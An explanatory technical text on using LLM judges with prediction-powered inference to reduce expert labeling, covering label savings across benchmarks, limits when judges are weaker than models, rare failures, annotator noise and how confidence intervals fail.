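*Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* measured the saving in human labels for estimating win rates on Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench. For every pair of models with enough human votes (121 pairs on Chatbot Arena and 14 on MT-Bench), the researchers calculated the squared correlation between the judge's and people's preferences, then averaged it over the pairs.

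GPT-4 saved 12.2% of the votes on Chatbot Arena and 11.9% on MT-Bench. That is no better than the 7% to 13% that Chaganty and colleagues reported in 2018 for other tasks with much cruder metrics. Three small reward models, which score answers by how much people are likely to prefer them, saved between 5.7% and 12.2%.

Fine-tuning a model saved more labels than using a larger one. Training Skywork-8B, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, on human votes raised the share of labels saved from 8.3% to 24.8% on Chatbot Arena and from 7.5% to 12.6% on MT-Bench. The researchers excluded all votes involving the model under evaluation from the training data, so the gain should carry over to a new model. But the training used thousands of earlier votes, which are not deducted from the 24.8%. Fine-tuning therefore suits an organization that already has many votes and expects to evaluate many new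 models.

The same paper also replaced the human voters with GPT-4 and used the small reward models as judges. On Chatbot Arena, the smallest reward model saved 22.8% of GPT-4's verdicts but only 10.6% of the human votes. On both datasets, all three reward models saved a larger share of GPT-4's verdicts than of the human votes. Tests that use a strong model in place of experts can therefore make the saving look too large.

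Newer judges don't necessarily predict votes better, since GPT-5.2 didn't seem to save any in the test by Chen and colleagues.

### Differences between translation systems

Gao and colleagues calculated the saving for 25 to 35 automatic metrics on each of six datasets from WMT, an annual machine translation competition. They were estimating the difference in average human score between two systems on the same texts. The table gives the percentage of human scores saved, averaged over all pairs of systems.

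| Metric | English–German | English–Russian | Chinese–English | English–Chinese | Japanese–English | Czech–Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on that dataset | 15.5 | 13.5 | 9.3 | 18.6 | 10.1 | 12.4 |
| COMET | 14.0 | 10.2 | 9.3 | 14.9 | 9.6 | 11.2 |
| BLEURT-20 | 10.2 | 6.9 | 5.1 | 14.0 | 9.3 | 11.1 |
| GEMBA | – | – | – | 9.0 | 6.2 | 6.9 |
| chrF | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 4.4 | 7.9 |
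| BLEU | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 4.3 |

COMET and BLEURT are neural networks that learned from human ratings, as did the best metric on each dataset. GEMBA, which prompts a general-purpose language model, saved fewer expert labels than they did on all three datasets that included it. BLEU and chrF count the words or characters that a translation shares with a reference text, and BLEU saved almost no labels.

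GEMBA's results also show that a judge can rank systems very well and still save few labels. On Japanese–English, its average scores for the 17 systems correlated at 0.985 with the human averages, but it saved only 6.2% of labels. Averaging over more than a thousand texts removes most of the noise in a judge's scores, while the saving depends on how well the judge predicts the human scores on individual texts.

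The savings are low partly because differences between systems are hard to predict. On Czech–Ukrainian, metric and human scores had an average correlation of 0.43 for a single system but 0.25 for the difference between two systems. Squaring these correlations gives a saving of roughly 18% for one system's average score and 6% for a difference. On Chinese–English, the same calculation gives 12% and 3%.

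Gao and colleagues tested whether the squared correlation predicts real savings by repeatedly drawing samples of human scores. They counted how many scores it took to detect each difference between two systems 80% of the time, with and without each metric. Metrics with higher predicted savings saved more, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 between predicted and actual savings. Most of the scores saved came from pairs of similar systems, because large differences take few human scores to detect even without a metric.

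### A current judge and expert labels

The R-Judge test by Merad and colleagues is closer to the running example, because it estimated a single rate, the share of unsafe conversations, and experts supplied the labels. With Claude Sonnet 4.6's judgments added, 100 expert labels gave an estimate as precise as 143 to 157 expert labels would give alone, a saving of 30% to 36% of expert labels. The 90% intervals were 16% to 20% narrower than with the 100 labels alone.

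The largest gain came from dividing the conversations into five areas of use, such as programming and finance, and giving the judge a separate weight in each. Choosing conversations by Claude's stated confidence did about as well or slightly worse.

### Thirty labeled searches

In *PRECISE*, Divekar and Majumder (2026) applied PPI to product search at Amazon. They estimated the average share of the first four results that are relevant to a shopper's query. People label individual products, but the estimate is an average over queries, so the judge's prediction for each query combines its probabilities for the four products.

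On a public set of shopping queries, 30 labeled queries alone gave a standard error of 4.45 points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments of 60,000 more queries reduced it to 3.50. This is the 21% reduction from the conversion example, and it makes the estimate about as precise as one from 48 or 49 labeled queries alone. The cheaper Claude 3 Haiku reduced the standard error to 3.86, which matches the precision of about 40 labeled queries.

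These savings are uncertain because another table in the same paper contradicts them. For the same 30 labeled and 60,000 judged queries, it gives a standard error of 4.45 with Sonnet, which means no saving, and 4.80 with Haiku, which is worse than using the labels alone. It also shows Sonnet's standard error rising as the pool grows from 300 queries to 60,000, although a larger pool should lower it slightly. Chance may explain some of this. Divekar and Majumder drew 50 samples of labels for their plots, and if the tables use the same number, each standard error could easily be off by 10%. They also used the 30 labels to recalibrate the judge's probabilities, and reusing labels this way can bias the correction.

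Even if the 38% saving is right, it was expensive. Sonnet's judgments cost $946 and replaced 18 or 19 labeled queries, or about $50 each. Haiku's cost $79 and replaced about 10, or $8 each. By the variance formula, having the models judge only 3,000 queries would give nearly the same precision for 5% of the price, because that pool is already 100 times the size of the labeled sample.

### What a deployment can prove

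Researchers have so far measured the savings on datasets with complete human labels, by hiding most of the labels. Boyeau and colleagues found narrower confidence intervals in tests of image classifiers, protein models and chatbots. Such tests let researchers check the estimates against the full set of labels, but they also guarantee that the labeled outputs are a random sample of the whole. Merad and colleagues warn that in practice the labels are often older than the rest of the data.

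Divekar and Majumder also describe a real deployment, in a shopping app for India where many people type Hindi words in Latin letters. The team wanted to know whether search would improve if a language model rewrote the queries. One version translated them into English and corrected mistakes. The other did the same but kept Indian terms such as "kurti", a type of tunic. In two hours, annotators labeled the results of 100 queries, and the judge graded another 8,400. The table gives the estimated share of relevant results among the first four, counting partial matches as irrelevant. (The paper disguises the true levels.)

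| Estimate | Original search | Simple rewriting | Rewriting that keeps Indian terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 labeled queries alone | 61.1% | 65.7% | 63.6% |
| Judge alone | 82.0% | 84.0% | 84.3% |
| Corrected estimate | 55.3% | 60.3% | 59.4% |

The corrected estimate ranked simple rewriting above the other version. Simple rewriting also did better in a trial with real users, where it raised daily sales by 4.07%, compared with 1.74% for the other version. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, says the correction made it possible to tell the versions apart.

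But the 100 labeled queries had ranked them correctly without the judge. The paper gives six comparisons, covering the top one, two or four results under a strict and a loose definition of relevance. The labels alone put simple rewriting first in all six, while the corrected estimates did so in only three. The two rewriting versions were never more than 0.9 points apart after correction, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for them. The deployment is evidence that a team can get a corrected estimate quickly, but it doesn't show that the judge saved any labels.

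A team using one of these methods can estimate from its own data how many expert labels it saved, but it can't observe the number directly because it never collects the labels that the method makes unnecessary. The software by Merad and colleagues reports an effective sample size with every estimate, and a team could publish that figure with its results.

### High and low savings

The table puts the results in the same units.

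| Target | Judge | Human labels | Label saving | 100 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, Chatbot Arena | GPT-4 | Votes on 121 pairs of models | 12% | 114 |
| Win rate, Chatbot Arena | Skywork-8B, fine-tuned | Same votes | 25% | 133 |
| Win rate, MT-Bench | GPT-4 | Votes on 14 pairs of models | 12% | 114 |
| Win rate, MT-Bench | Skywork-8B, fine-tuned | Same votes | 13% | 114 |
| Difference between translation systems | Best metric | Scores on 1,098 to 1,955 texts | 9–19% | 110–123 |
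| Difference between translation systems | GEMBA | Scores on 1,098 to 1,955 texts | 6–9% | 107–110 |
| Difference between translation systems | BLEU | Scores on 1,098 to 1,955 texts | 0.3–4% | 100–104 |
| Share of unsafe conversations | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 expert labels | 30–36% | 143–157 |
| Relevance of search results | Claude 3 Sonnet | 30 labeled queries | 38%, or none | 162, or 100 |

The two highest figures are for targets that describe a single system. The win rates and translation scores compare two systems, and it is harder for a judge to predict which of two outputs a person will prefer than to recognize an unsafe conversation. The studies also differ in many other ways, including the judge and the kind of label, so the table alone isn't enough to establish why the figures differ. The translation data are better evidence that comparisons are harder, because the same metrics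 predicted the same human scores less well when the target was the difference between two systems.

Training on the right kind of human judgment also helps. Fine-tuning tripled Skywork-8B's label saving on Chatbot Arena. It helped much less on MT-Bench, which had only about a tenth as many votes to learn from. In translation, specialized metrics beat a general-purpose language model.

### Forecasting the saving

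Before paying for a full expert sample, a developer can forecast the saving from the squared correlation in a small pilot.

If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are already known, *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* shows how to do without a pilot. For right-or-wrong grades, its formulas simplify to

squared correlation = J² × p(1 − p) / [F(1 − F)]

p is the expected error rate, F is the share of outputs the judge would flag at that error rate, and J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. In the running example, the formula gives 0.65² × 0.16 / 0.177 = 0.38, as before. The forecast depends on the error rate as well as the judge. If the same judge graded a model that was wrong only 5% of the time, it would save about 17% of the labels, compared with 43% at an error rate of 50%.

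The paper also calculates how many labels a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. Suppose the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change from a known error rate of 20%, using a test at the 5% level. The standard error must then be at most 5/2.8, or about 1.8 points, where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 for the test and 0.84 for the 80% chance. Setting the variance formula for the best weight equal to the square of that standard error gives the number of labels:

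| Judged pool | Expert labels needed | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| No judge | 503 | – |
| 500 outputs | 396 | 21% |
| 10,000 outputs | 317 | 37% |

Under Arawjo's simpler rule, a judge is worth using if its squared correlation with human grades is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. None of the off-the-shelf judges for win rates or translation reaches 0.4, and even Claude Sonnet 4.6 on R-Judge falls between 0.2 and 0.4.

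The rule makes sense for the small studies Arawjo has in mind. In one of his examples, a judge grades 80 items per model and people label 25 of them. By the variance formula, those 25 labels would be worth about 34 if the squared correlation were 0.4, and about 29 if it were 0.2. Uncertainty about the best weight could easily cancel a gain of four labels. But for an organization that collects 10,000 human votes a year, a judge with a squared correlation of 0.12 could save about 1,200 of them, at little cost if judge calls are cheap.

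A pilot overestimates the savings if the developer also uses it to choose among judges. Suppose a developer tests 30 judges on 50 labeled outputs, and all 30 judges grade at random. The best of them will typically show a squared correlation of about 0.10 by luck, close to what GPT-4 achieved on Chatbot Arena. Testing the chosen judge on a second set of labels, not used to choose it, would show that it saves no expert labels.

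## Why are the savings sometimes small, however many outputs the judge scores?

The share of expert labels that a judge saves can't exceed its squared correlation with the experts, however many outputs it grades. That correlation may be low because the judge is no better at the task than the model it grades. Even a very good judge may have a low correlation if wrong outputs are rare or the experts disagree with one another.

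### Judges no better than the model they grade

Developers most need help grading new models, which may be better than any available judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that when the model is better than the judge, using the judge can reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most half.

Their first result, a special case of the efficiency bound described earlier, is that no unbiased estimator that uses only right-or-wrong grades from the judge and the experts can save more labels than PPI with the best weight. They then show that the squared correlation is at most 0.5 if the judge's rate of agreement with the experts is at least 50% but no higher than the model's accuracy.

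In a simplified version of their argument, we try to guess the expert's grade from the judge's verdict. Let a be the share of outputs on which the judge agrees with the experts, and b the share of outputs that are right. Following the judge is wrong 1 − a of the time, and always guessing "right" is wrong 1 − b of the time. Reversing the judge or always guessing "wrong" is no better, because a and b are at least one half. Since a is no higher than b, even the best guess is wrong at least 1 − b of the time.

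Now take all the outputs with the same verdict, and let m be the share for which the best guess is wrong. The experts' grades within this group have a variance of m(1 − m), which is at least m/2 because m is at most one half. Averaged over both verdicts, the judge therefore leaves a variance of at least (1 − b)/2 unexplained. The total variance is b(1 − b), so

squared correlation ≤ 1 − [(1 − b)/2] / [b(1 − b)] = 1 − 1/(2b)

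This limit is never above 0.5, and it is lower for weaker models. If 80% of outputs are right, as in the running example, the limit is 0.375. A judge would reach it by catching all 40 wrong outputs in the expert sample while also flagging 40 acceptable ones. The limit doesn't apply to the judge in the example, because it agrees with the experts on 87% of outputs, which is more than 80%, but its squared correlation is only slightly higher, at 0.38.

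The limit on savings rises gradually as the judge improves. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can save at most three quarters of the labels. The limit can also be much lower than one half. Suppose the judge grades yes-or-no questions against its own answers, and the new model gets right every question the judge does, plus some that the judge gets wrong. Whenever the model is wrong, the judge has the same wrong answer and marks the model correct. The only answers it marks wrong are the correct ones it missed itself. Such a judge ranks better models lower, and it can save at most 11% of the labels.

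Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as judges. The savings stayed below one half, often far below, except when the judges graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, the savings with GPT-4 as judge came close to one half for some models. The earlier test on the same benchmark saved only 12% with GPT-4. The difference is probably because Dorner and colleagues pooled each model's matches against all its opponents, so a judge could predict many results just by recognizing weak opponents.

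### When checking is easier than doing

The comparison between agreement and the model's score makes sense only if judging is about as hard as the task. When judging is much easier, a judge can exceed the limit even with the best models. The judges in those tests are also old models. Recent papers seldom report squared correlations, but many report Cohen's kappa. For right-or-wrong grades, the square of a positive kappa is never higher than the squared correlation, and the two are nearly equal if the judge and the experts reject similar shares of outputs.

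In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 checked Claude Opus 4.8's work on 50 tasks against detailed criteria. It agreed with people on 96% of 941 decisions, with a kappa of 0.90, which implies a saving of about 80%. By the human grades, Opus fully completed only 28% of the tasks without written guidance. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol grade answers to questions about obscure knowledge, including its own. It answered only 37% of the questions completely, yet its grades for those answers matched the human ones 93% of the time. The kappa of 0.86 suggests a saving of roughly three quarters, although the conversion is less exact with three possible grades. The best judge in *Legal Research Bench* (2026) had a kappa of 0.73 with the majority of experts, which implies a saving of about half.

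Savings are much less predictable when people choose between two answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested six frontier models as judges on two sets of such choices. Their average accuracy was 89% on one set and 68% on the other. If each answer is equally likely to win and the judge errs equally in both directions, the correlation is twice the accuracy minus 1. Squaring the correlations implies savings of about 61% and 13%. A majority vote of all six was hardly more accurate than a single judge.

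Outputs are harder to check when the judge has to work out the answer itself. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with a judge that costs less than 1% as much. The cheaper judge was almost as accurate at deciding whether supplied evidence supported an answer, but it was 7 to 28 points behind on expert knowledge, code, math and logic puzzles.

A developer can also get past the limit by using more information than the two grades. In the running example, knowing which questions are factual and which are open-ended raises the possible saving from 38% to 50%. Better sampling can also help, but its gains overlap with those from correcting the estimate. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) sorted outputs into ten groups by the judge's score, took human labels from each group in proportion to its size, and averaged them. Correcting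 the result with the judge's scores then reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%. An active sampling method beat the same method with uniform sampling for 18 of 19 question-answering systems, but it beat this simpler procedure for only four.

### Balanced agreement

How often the judge agrees with the experts is a poor guide to how many expert labels it saves. Suppose 90% of outputs are right and a judge rejects a random 10% of all outputs. It agrees with the experts 82% of the time and its 90% approval rate is accurate, but it saves no labels.

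Dorner and colleagues suggest balanced agreement instead, which is the average of the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The random judge scores 50%, the lowest value for a judge that isn't worse than chance. The judge in the running example scores 82.5%. Doubling balanced agreement and subtracting 1 gives J, the measure from the section on medical tests, and J sets limits on the saving:

4b(1 − b) × J² ≤ squared correlation ≤ J

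For the running example, the limits are 0.27 and 0.65. On MMLU, the actual values were much closer to the lower limit. The lower limit contains b(1 − b), so it falls toward zero as wrong outputs become rare.

### Rare failures

Suppose a judge catches 90% of wrong outputs and accepts 95% of acceptable ones. The table shows what happens as the model it grades improves:

| Outputs that are wrong | Wrong outputs flagged, per 10,000 | Acceptable outputs flagged, per 10,000 | Agreement with experts | Squared correlation |
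|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,700 | 350 | 93.5% | 0.72 |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 94.5% | 0.56 |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 94.8% | 0.41 |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 95.0% | 0.13 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 95.0% | 0.01 |

The judge is equally good in every row, and its agreement with the experts even rises slightly. But the squared correlation is the product of two differences:

(share of wrong outputs flagged − share of acceptable outputs flagged) × (share wrong among flagged outputs − share wrong among accepted outputs)

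The first difference is always 0.85. The second falls from 0.84 when 30% of outputs are wrong to 0.15 when 1% are. At 1%, most flags are false alarms, so a flag is weak evidence of what an expert would say. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) reports a similar problem in validating a judge on answers from GPT-6 and Claude models. On two of its measures, kappa was low despite high agreement because one label was much more common than the other.

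The factor-of-two limit also applies to this judge once fewer than about 5% of outputs are wrong, because the judge then makes more mistakes than the model. This can happen even when the judge is the more capable of the two.

When failures are rare, reducing false alarms helps far more than catching more errors. Suppose the error rate is 1% and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, which gives a squared correlation of 0.13. Raising the sensitivity to 100% increases it only to 0.16, while raising the specificity to 99% increases it to 0.42, and to 99.9%, 0.81. False alarms also inflate the naive estimate, here to 5.9%, as they did with the antibody test. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same effect in content moderation. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) reports that a false-alarm rate of just 1% in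 the judges monitoring the education company MagicSchool's products was enough to hide the real failures and overwhelm the reviewers.

Measuring rare failures also takes many expert labels. Estimating a 1% error rate to within half a percentage point takes about 1,520 random labels without a judge and 1,320 with this one. If the experts instead labeled a much larger share of the flagged outputs, about 410 labels would be enough in theory, 170 for flagged outputs and 240 for accepted ones. But only about one in 940 accepted outputs is wrong, so in three samples out of four the experts would find no errors among those 240. The developer would then have little idea how many errors the judge had missed.

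*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) collects failures under conditions that make them more common, then estimates how often they normally occur. Direct sampling with the same number of labels found no failures for most of the targets. ALE is risky if the failures that normally occur seldom appear under the changed conditions. Some estimates were then far too low, and others were far too high because they depended on a single rare failure.

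### Experts who disagree

In 2018, Chaganty and colleagues reported savings of only 7% to 13%. Their analysis showed that the savings were small both because metrics such as ROUGE were crude and because the human grades were noisy.

They treated each human grade as the average opinion of all possible annotators plus random noise from the person who happened to give it. (Errors that all experts share are a separate problem.) Let g be the variance of that noise divided by the variance of the average opinion between outputs. Let r² be the metric's squared correlation with the average opinion, not with single grades. A metric can predict the average opinion but not the noise, so with unlimited metric scores

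data efficiency = (1 + g) / (1 − r² + g)

Data efficiency is the factor by which the metric reduces the number of human grades needed. If g is 1, even a perfect metric has a data efficiency of 2, so it saves only half the grades.

Chaganty and colleagues collected 10,000 judgments from crowdworkers on news summaries and answers to questions. The last column of the table follows from their formula, with r² set to 1:

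| Question to annotators | Noise (g) | Saving with a perfect metric |
|---|---|---|
| How fluent is the summary? | 1.23 | 45% |
| How good is the summary overall? | 1.00 | 50% |
| Is the answer correct according to any source passage? | 0.95 | 51% |
| How free of repetition is the summary? | 0.61 | 62% |
| How much editing does the summary need? | 0.36 | 74% |

They also estimated that the existing metrics would have saved 30% to 41% if the human grades had contained no noise.

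When annotators corrected each summary instead of rating it, g fell to about a third of its value for overall quality, and the saving for one summarization system rose from 6% to 13%. But editing a summary cost about $0.40, compared with $0.15 for rating one, and the lower noise doesn't make up for the higher price. Editing also measures something slightly different from overall quality. Two other changes were cheaper. A three-point scale produced less noise than a five-point one, and asking annotators to highlight the text that supported their decision improved the grades at no extra cost.

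Having two people grade each output also reduces the noise, but it is usually a poor use of their time. If g is 1 and r² is 0.5, the metric saves 25% of the grades when one person grades each output and 33% when two people's grades are averaged. Despite the larger saving, grading 100 outputs twice gives a less precise estimate than grading 200 outputs once, with a variance one third higher.

### Judges that agree as well as a human

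The formula also lets us find the limit from the experts' grades alone. If the noise in their grades is independent from one expert to another, the correlation between two experts' grades is 1/(1 + g), which is also the saving a perfect judge would achieve. For a judge that is only as good as another expert, the saving is the square of that correlation.

In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 AI-generated research ideas, and their scores correlated at 0.57 with one another on average. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated at 0.59 with the experts', which *InsightPro* cites as support for using it as a judge. But a judge with that correlation saves only about 35% of the labels, and even a perfect judge would save at most 57% of single-expert labels. Experts agreed more closely in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), where people and an AI judge decided whether answers broke specific rules. Kappa was 0.76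 between two people and 0.71 between a person and the judge, so the judge would save about half of the labels.

Comparing a judge with a group of experts can make the judge look better than it is. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) found that its judge agreed with the majority vote more often than the annotators agreed with one another, but cautions that a vote averages out individual noise. A saving calculated from such votes is also measured in votes, each of which requires several labels.

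Some questions are so subjective that no judge could save many labels. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators rated how comprehensive AI-written legal reasoning was. Their agreement was 0.09 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, so even a perfect judge would save only about a tenth of the labels. When the question was whether particular things occurred in the text, the AI judges in the same study matched 96% to 98% of the human labels. Replacing a general rating with several factual questions may therefore save more labels than finding a better judge, if the answers still measure what the developer wants to know.

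Noise also helps explain why judges save so few labels in comparisons between two systems. Subtracting one system's scores from the other's removes much of the real variation, but the noise in the two human scores adds up. If the systems' true scores have a correlation of 0.5 across inputs, g is twice as large for the difference as for either system alone. Gao and colleagues did not model annotator disagreement separately, so the low savings in their translation data may be partly due to noise in the human scores, not only to the metrics.

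## When are the confidence intervals wrong?

Whether a 95% confidence interval contains the target 95% of the time depends mostly on how the developer collects and uses the expert labels. A judge that predicts expert grades poorly saves few labels, but it doesn't invalidate the interval. If the developer collects or uses the labels incorrectly, the software still returns an estimate and a margin of error, and both often look reasonable.

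### Labels that are not a random sample

Suppose the experts review only outputs that the judge flagged. In the running example, they would reject 65.2% of them. The judge's average in this sample is 100%, so the correction term is 34.8 points, and plain PPI estimates the error rate as 26% − 34.8%, or about −9%. The interval runs from −16% to −2%, so it contains no possible error rate.

An impossible answer at least reveals the mistake. Other ways of choosing 200 outputs give believable answers that are just as wrong:

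| Outputs the experts see | Judge's average in sample | Experts' average | Plain PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 23% | 20% | 23.0% | 21.7% |
| 100 flagged, 100 accepted | 50% | 35.5% | 11.5% | 21.6% |
| Complaints, half of them about wrong outputs | 42.5% | 50% | 33.5% | 39% |
| Flagged only | 100% | 65.2% | −9% | Undefined |

(The PPI++ column uses a weight fitted to the 200 outputs alone. In the complaints row, the judge still catches 75% of wrong outputs and accepts 90% of acceptable ones.)

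PPI++ gives a correct result in the second row because the developer chose those outputs by the judge's verdict alone. The error rate the experts find among flagged outputs, and among accepted ones, is therefore about the same as in a random sample. Choosing outputs by user complaints makes the error rate too high in both groups, because users complain more often about wrong outputs, including those the judge accepted, and weighting by verdict can't correct for this. The Rogan-Gladen estimator would work here only if the judge were equally accurate on outputs that drew complaints and outputs that didn't.

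One warning sign is a large gap between the judge's average in the expert sample and in the pool. Arawjo's software checks for such gaps. For confidence intervals on numeric scores, it also responds by moving the weight on the judge toward 1, halfway if the gap is two standard errors. In the running example, the gap of 3 points is only one standard error, so the rule would change nothing. In the complaints row, the rule would improve the estimate by moving it from 39% toward 33.5%, but in the second row it would move a good estimate toward 11.5%. The right response depends on how the developer chose the outputs, which can't be determined from the scores alone.

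A random sample can also become biased after it is drawn, if the experts don't grade all of it. If the developer draws 230 outputs and the experts skip 30 that are too hard to grade, the other 200 might show an error rate of 20%. If half of the skipped outputs are wrong, the rate for the full draw is 24%. The judge's average may be nearly the same with or without the skipped outputs, so comparing it with the average for the pool might not reveal the problem. The developer can fix this by getting a grade for every output in the draw, or can at least report how many are missing. Where random labeling is impossible, Arawjo advises researchers to say so and to prefer tests that compare systems on the same items, which were the least sensitive to mild departures from random labeling in his simulations.

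### A judge tuned on the same labels

Suppose the developer reads the 26 disagreements in the expert sample and adds rules to the judge's prompt until 20 of them disappear. If the rules fit only those outputs, the judge still flags 26% of the pool and makes as many mistakes there as before. But in the expert sample, only 4 of the 16 false alarms and 2 of the 10 missed errors remain, so the correction term falls from 3 points to 1. Plain PPI now gives 25.0% ± 2.5 instead of 23.0% ± 5.1. The estimate has moved back toward the naive 26% and the margin has halved, even though the developer has learned nothing new about the pool.

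Arawjo compares even informal changes to the judge's prompt, such as adjusting it after glancing at the disagreements, to p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one gives a significant result. He recommends tuning the judge on separate labels, either from a pilot study or from a random part of the data that the researcher sets aside before looking at any of it.

If the developer sets aside 50 of the 200 labels for tuning the judge's prompt, the remaining 150 give a PPI++ margin of about 5.1 points instead of 4.4. To make up for that, the tuning would have to raise the judge's correlation with the experts from 0.62 to about 0.73. When labels are scarce and the judge is already reasonable, it may be better not to tune the prompt.

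### Changes after labeling

If the judge changes, the old correction term no longer applies. Suppose the provider updates the judge, and the new version flags 29% of the same 10,000 outputs. Subtracting the old correction of 3 points gives an estimate of 26%. But if the new version flags 26% of the expert sample, where the experts rejected 20%, the correction should be 6 points and the estimate 23%. To fix this, the developer only has to run the new judge on the same 200 expert-labeled outputs. The expert labels are still good because the outputs haven't changed.

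A change in the outputs is harder to deal with, because the old labels describe outputs that the model or its users no longer produce. PPI can still use those labels if the developer knows what changed and the judge's errors stay the same within each kind of output. In the running example, half the outputs answered factual questions and half answered open-ended ones. The judge's average was right for the factual half and 6 points too high for the open-ended half, so it was 3 points too high overall. If open-ended questions later rise to 80% of the total, the correction should be 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 points. The developer can get this by weighting each label by the new share of its question type divided by the old share, which is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for factual labels and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for open-ended ones.

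The margin for plain PPI rises from 5.1 points to about 7.4, because the estimate now depends mostly on 100 labels from the kind of output where the judge is least reliable. Weighting also can't cover a new kind of question that the expert sample never included. If the mix of questions is the same but the model has started to make more mistakes, the developer needs the different assumption behind the Rogan-Gladen estimator, that the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. (Applying one model's correction to another model relies on the same assumption, with the poor results that Fiedler found.)

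A developer who doesn't know what changed needs fresh labels, and a small batch is not enough. Fifty labels would measure this judge's bias to within about 10 points, so they would detect only a very large change.

### Too few labels

PPI++ uses the same expert labels to set the weight on the judge and to estimate the error rate and its margin of error. This reuse makes almost no difference with thousands of labels, but with 20 the weight partly reflects chance.

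PPI++ confidence intervals can be too narrow because the standard variance formula treats the judge's weight as a known constant when it is an estimate. Suppose the judge's scores are random numbers. In a sample of 20, they will still show some correlation with the expert grades by chance, with an average squared correlation of about 5% for normally distributed scores. PPI++ therefore gives the judge some weight and reports a variance about 5% lower than with the labels alone. The true variance is about 5% higher than with the labels alone, because a random weight on random scores only adds noise. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that the formula always reports a lower variance than the labels alone would give, however bad the judge is.

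Their paper is also the source of the condition that Song and colleagues cite, that for normally distributed grades and a very large pool the judge helps only if its correlation with the experts exceeds 1/√(n − 2). The usual remedy for reusing labels is sample splitting. The developer sets the weight on one half of the labels and applies it to the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. Each weight is then independent of the labels it is used with, so the estimate is exactly unbiased. But each weight depends on only half as many labels, which raises the required correlation to 1/√(n/2 − 2):

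| Expert labels | Correlation needed, same labels for both steps | Correlation needed, with splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 30 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

The judge in the running example, at 0.62, passes easily even with 15 labels. For a judge like this, the greater danger is an interval that is too narrow. Mani and colleagues tested PPI++ on protein data, using AlphaFold predictions that had a correlation of 0.81 with the true labels. With 20 labels, the ordinary PPI++ interval contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than the intervals from split samples or from the labels alone. Splitting the sample therefore gives a more reliable interval but usually a somewhat less accurate estimate.

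Reusing the labels also causes the small bias that Chaganty and colleagues described. For right-or-wrong grades and a very large pool, the formula in *No Free Lunch* simplifies to

bias = weight × (2 × judge's flag rate − 1) / n

In the running example, the bias is about −0.14 points with 200 labels and −1.4 points with 20. The standard error with 20 labels is about 7 points, so the bias matters much less than the noise.

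Other remedies try to make the weight more stable. Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, estimated how often language models refuse to answer, using a large set of answers that people had labeled. They drew small human-labeled samples 350 times, with another 1,000 answers labeled only by a model. For one language model, PPI++ had 20% more error than the human labels alone, while for another it had about 30% less. They suspect that PPI++ failed where the judge's labels varied little. The weight is the covariance divided by the variance of the judge's grades, and dividing by a small number magnifies any error in the covariance. If a judge flags 5% of outputs, a sample of 20 contains one flagged output on average, and the expert's grade for that output can determine most of the weight.

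Their first remedy, ridge regression, adds a constant to the variance before dividing, which pulls the weight toward zero. They choose the constant by cross-validation on the labeled sample. In the running example, a constant of 0.05 would lower the weight from 0.59 to 0.46. The second remedy replaces the straight line with an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. Where PPI++ did 20% worse than the labels alone, both remedies did about 10% better. The gains were largest at around 20 labels, and with more labels the ridge version became almost identical to PPI++. Eyre and Madras measured the error of the estimates, not the coverage of intervals, so their results don't show whether the remedies also fix the margin.

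Arawjo's method, bootstrap-adaptive tuning, addresses both problems. Pulling the weight toward zero wasted good judges in his simulations, and pulling it toward 1 made poor judges worse than no judge. So he lets the labels choose. The software draws 800 new samples from the labeled outputs, with replacement, and computes the weight in each. The share of samples in which the weight is at least 0.5 becomes the target, and

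final weight = [n × estimated weight + 20 × target] / (n + 20)

With 30 labels, an estimated weight of 0.58 and a target of 0.70, the final weight is 0.63. The software then adds a term to the variance of the estimate to account for uncertainty in the weight. This term is the weight's variance multiplied by the squared gap between the judge's average in the pool and its average in the expert sample. The interval therefore widens most when the expert sample is unusual, which is also when an error in the weight changes the estimate most.

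Coverage stayed close to the intended level, with and without a judge, in 717,600 simulated analyses that ran the complete software on samples of 15 to 1,000 items. Arawjo also compared his method with sample splitting, which kept false positives slightly closer to 5% when labeling was random, but gave wider intervals and failed much more easily when labeling wasn't random. His method can miss a few more real differences than ordinary PPI++ when the judge is very good.

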